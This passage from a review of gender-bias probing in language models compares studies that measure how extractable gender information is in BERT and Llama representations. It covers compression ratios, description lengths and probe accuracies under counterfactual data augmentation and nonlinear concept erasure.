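Using counterfactual data from the start nearly doubled the description length of the gender labels, which Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count as the one clear success. The probe still saves 92 percent of the bits, down from 96, so gender remains very easy to extract. The two debiased models have very different compression scores but perform almost equally well on both benchmarks, so the score detects a difference in their representations that isn't visible in their predictions.

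In the final layer, the smaller BERT scores 23.47, slightly more than the larger one, so the final-layer scores don't support the paper's other conclusion, that larger models store more gender information. The difference between the two sizes appears in the first layer, where only the larger model has a high score.

### Other measures in recent work

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tests a method for removing gender from representations of Bias in Bios, and reports the description length itself rather than the compression ratio. From the method's mildest setting to its strongest, the probe's accuracy at predicting gender falls from 64.1 to 54.0 percent, while the description length rises only from 189.0 to 193.5. Accuracy at predicting occupations also falls, from 70.2 to 54.2 percent. Comparing these lengths with a compression ratio from another paper would require the uniform codelength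 in the same unit.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) uses accuracy instead of compression. It probes a three-billion-parameter Llama model for the gender of the name at the end of a message, and for whether the message is written in a style associated with women or with men. Accuracy peaks at 71.7 percent for the name and 98.8 percent for the style, and the paper interprets this as a sign that names contribute less to the model's later computation. The experiments with frozen representations give reason for caution, because the same gender information led to strong bias with one classification layer and weak bias with another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the online code, but applies it to highlight explanations, as Sun and colleagues did, rather than to gender.
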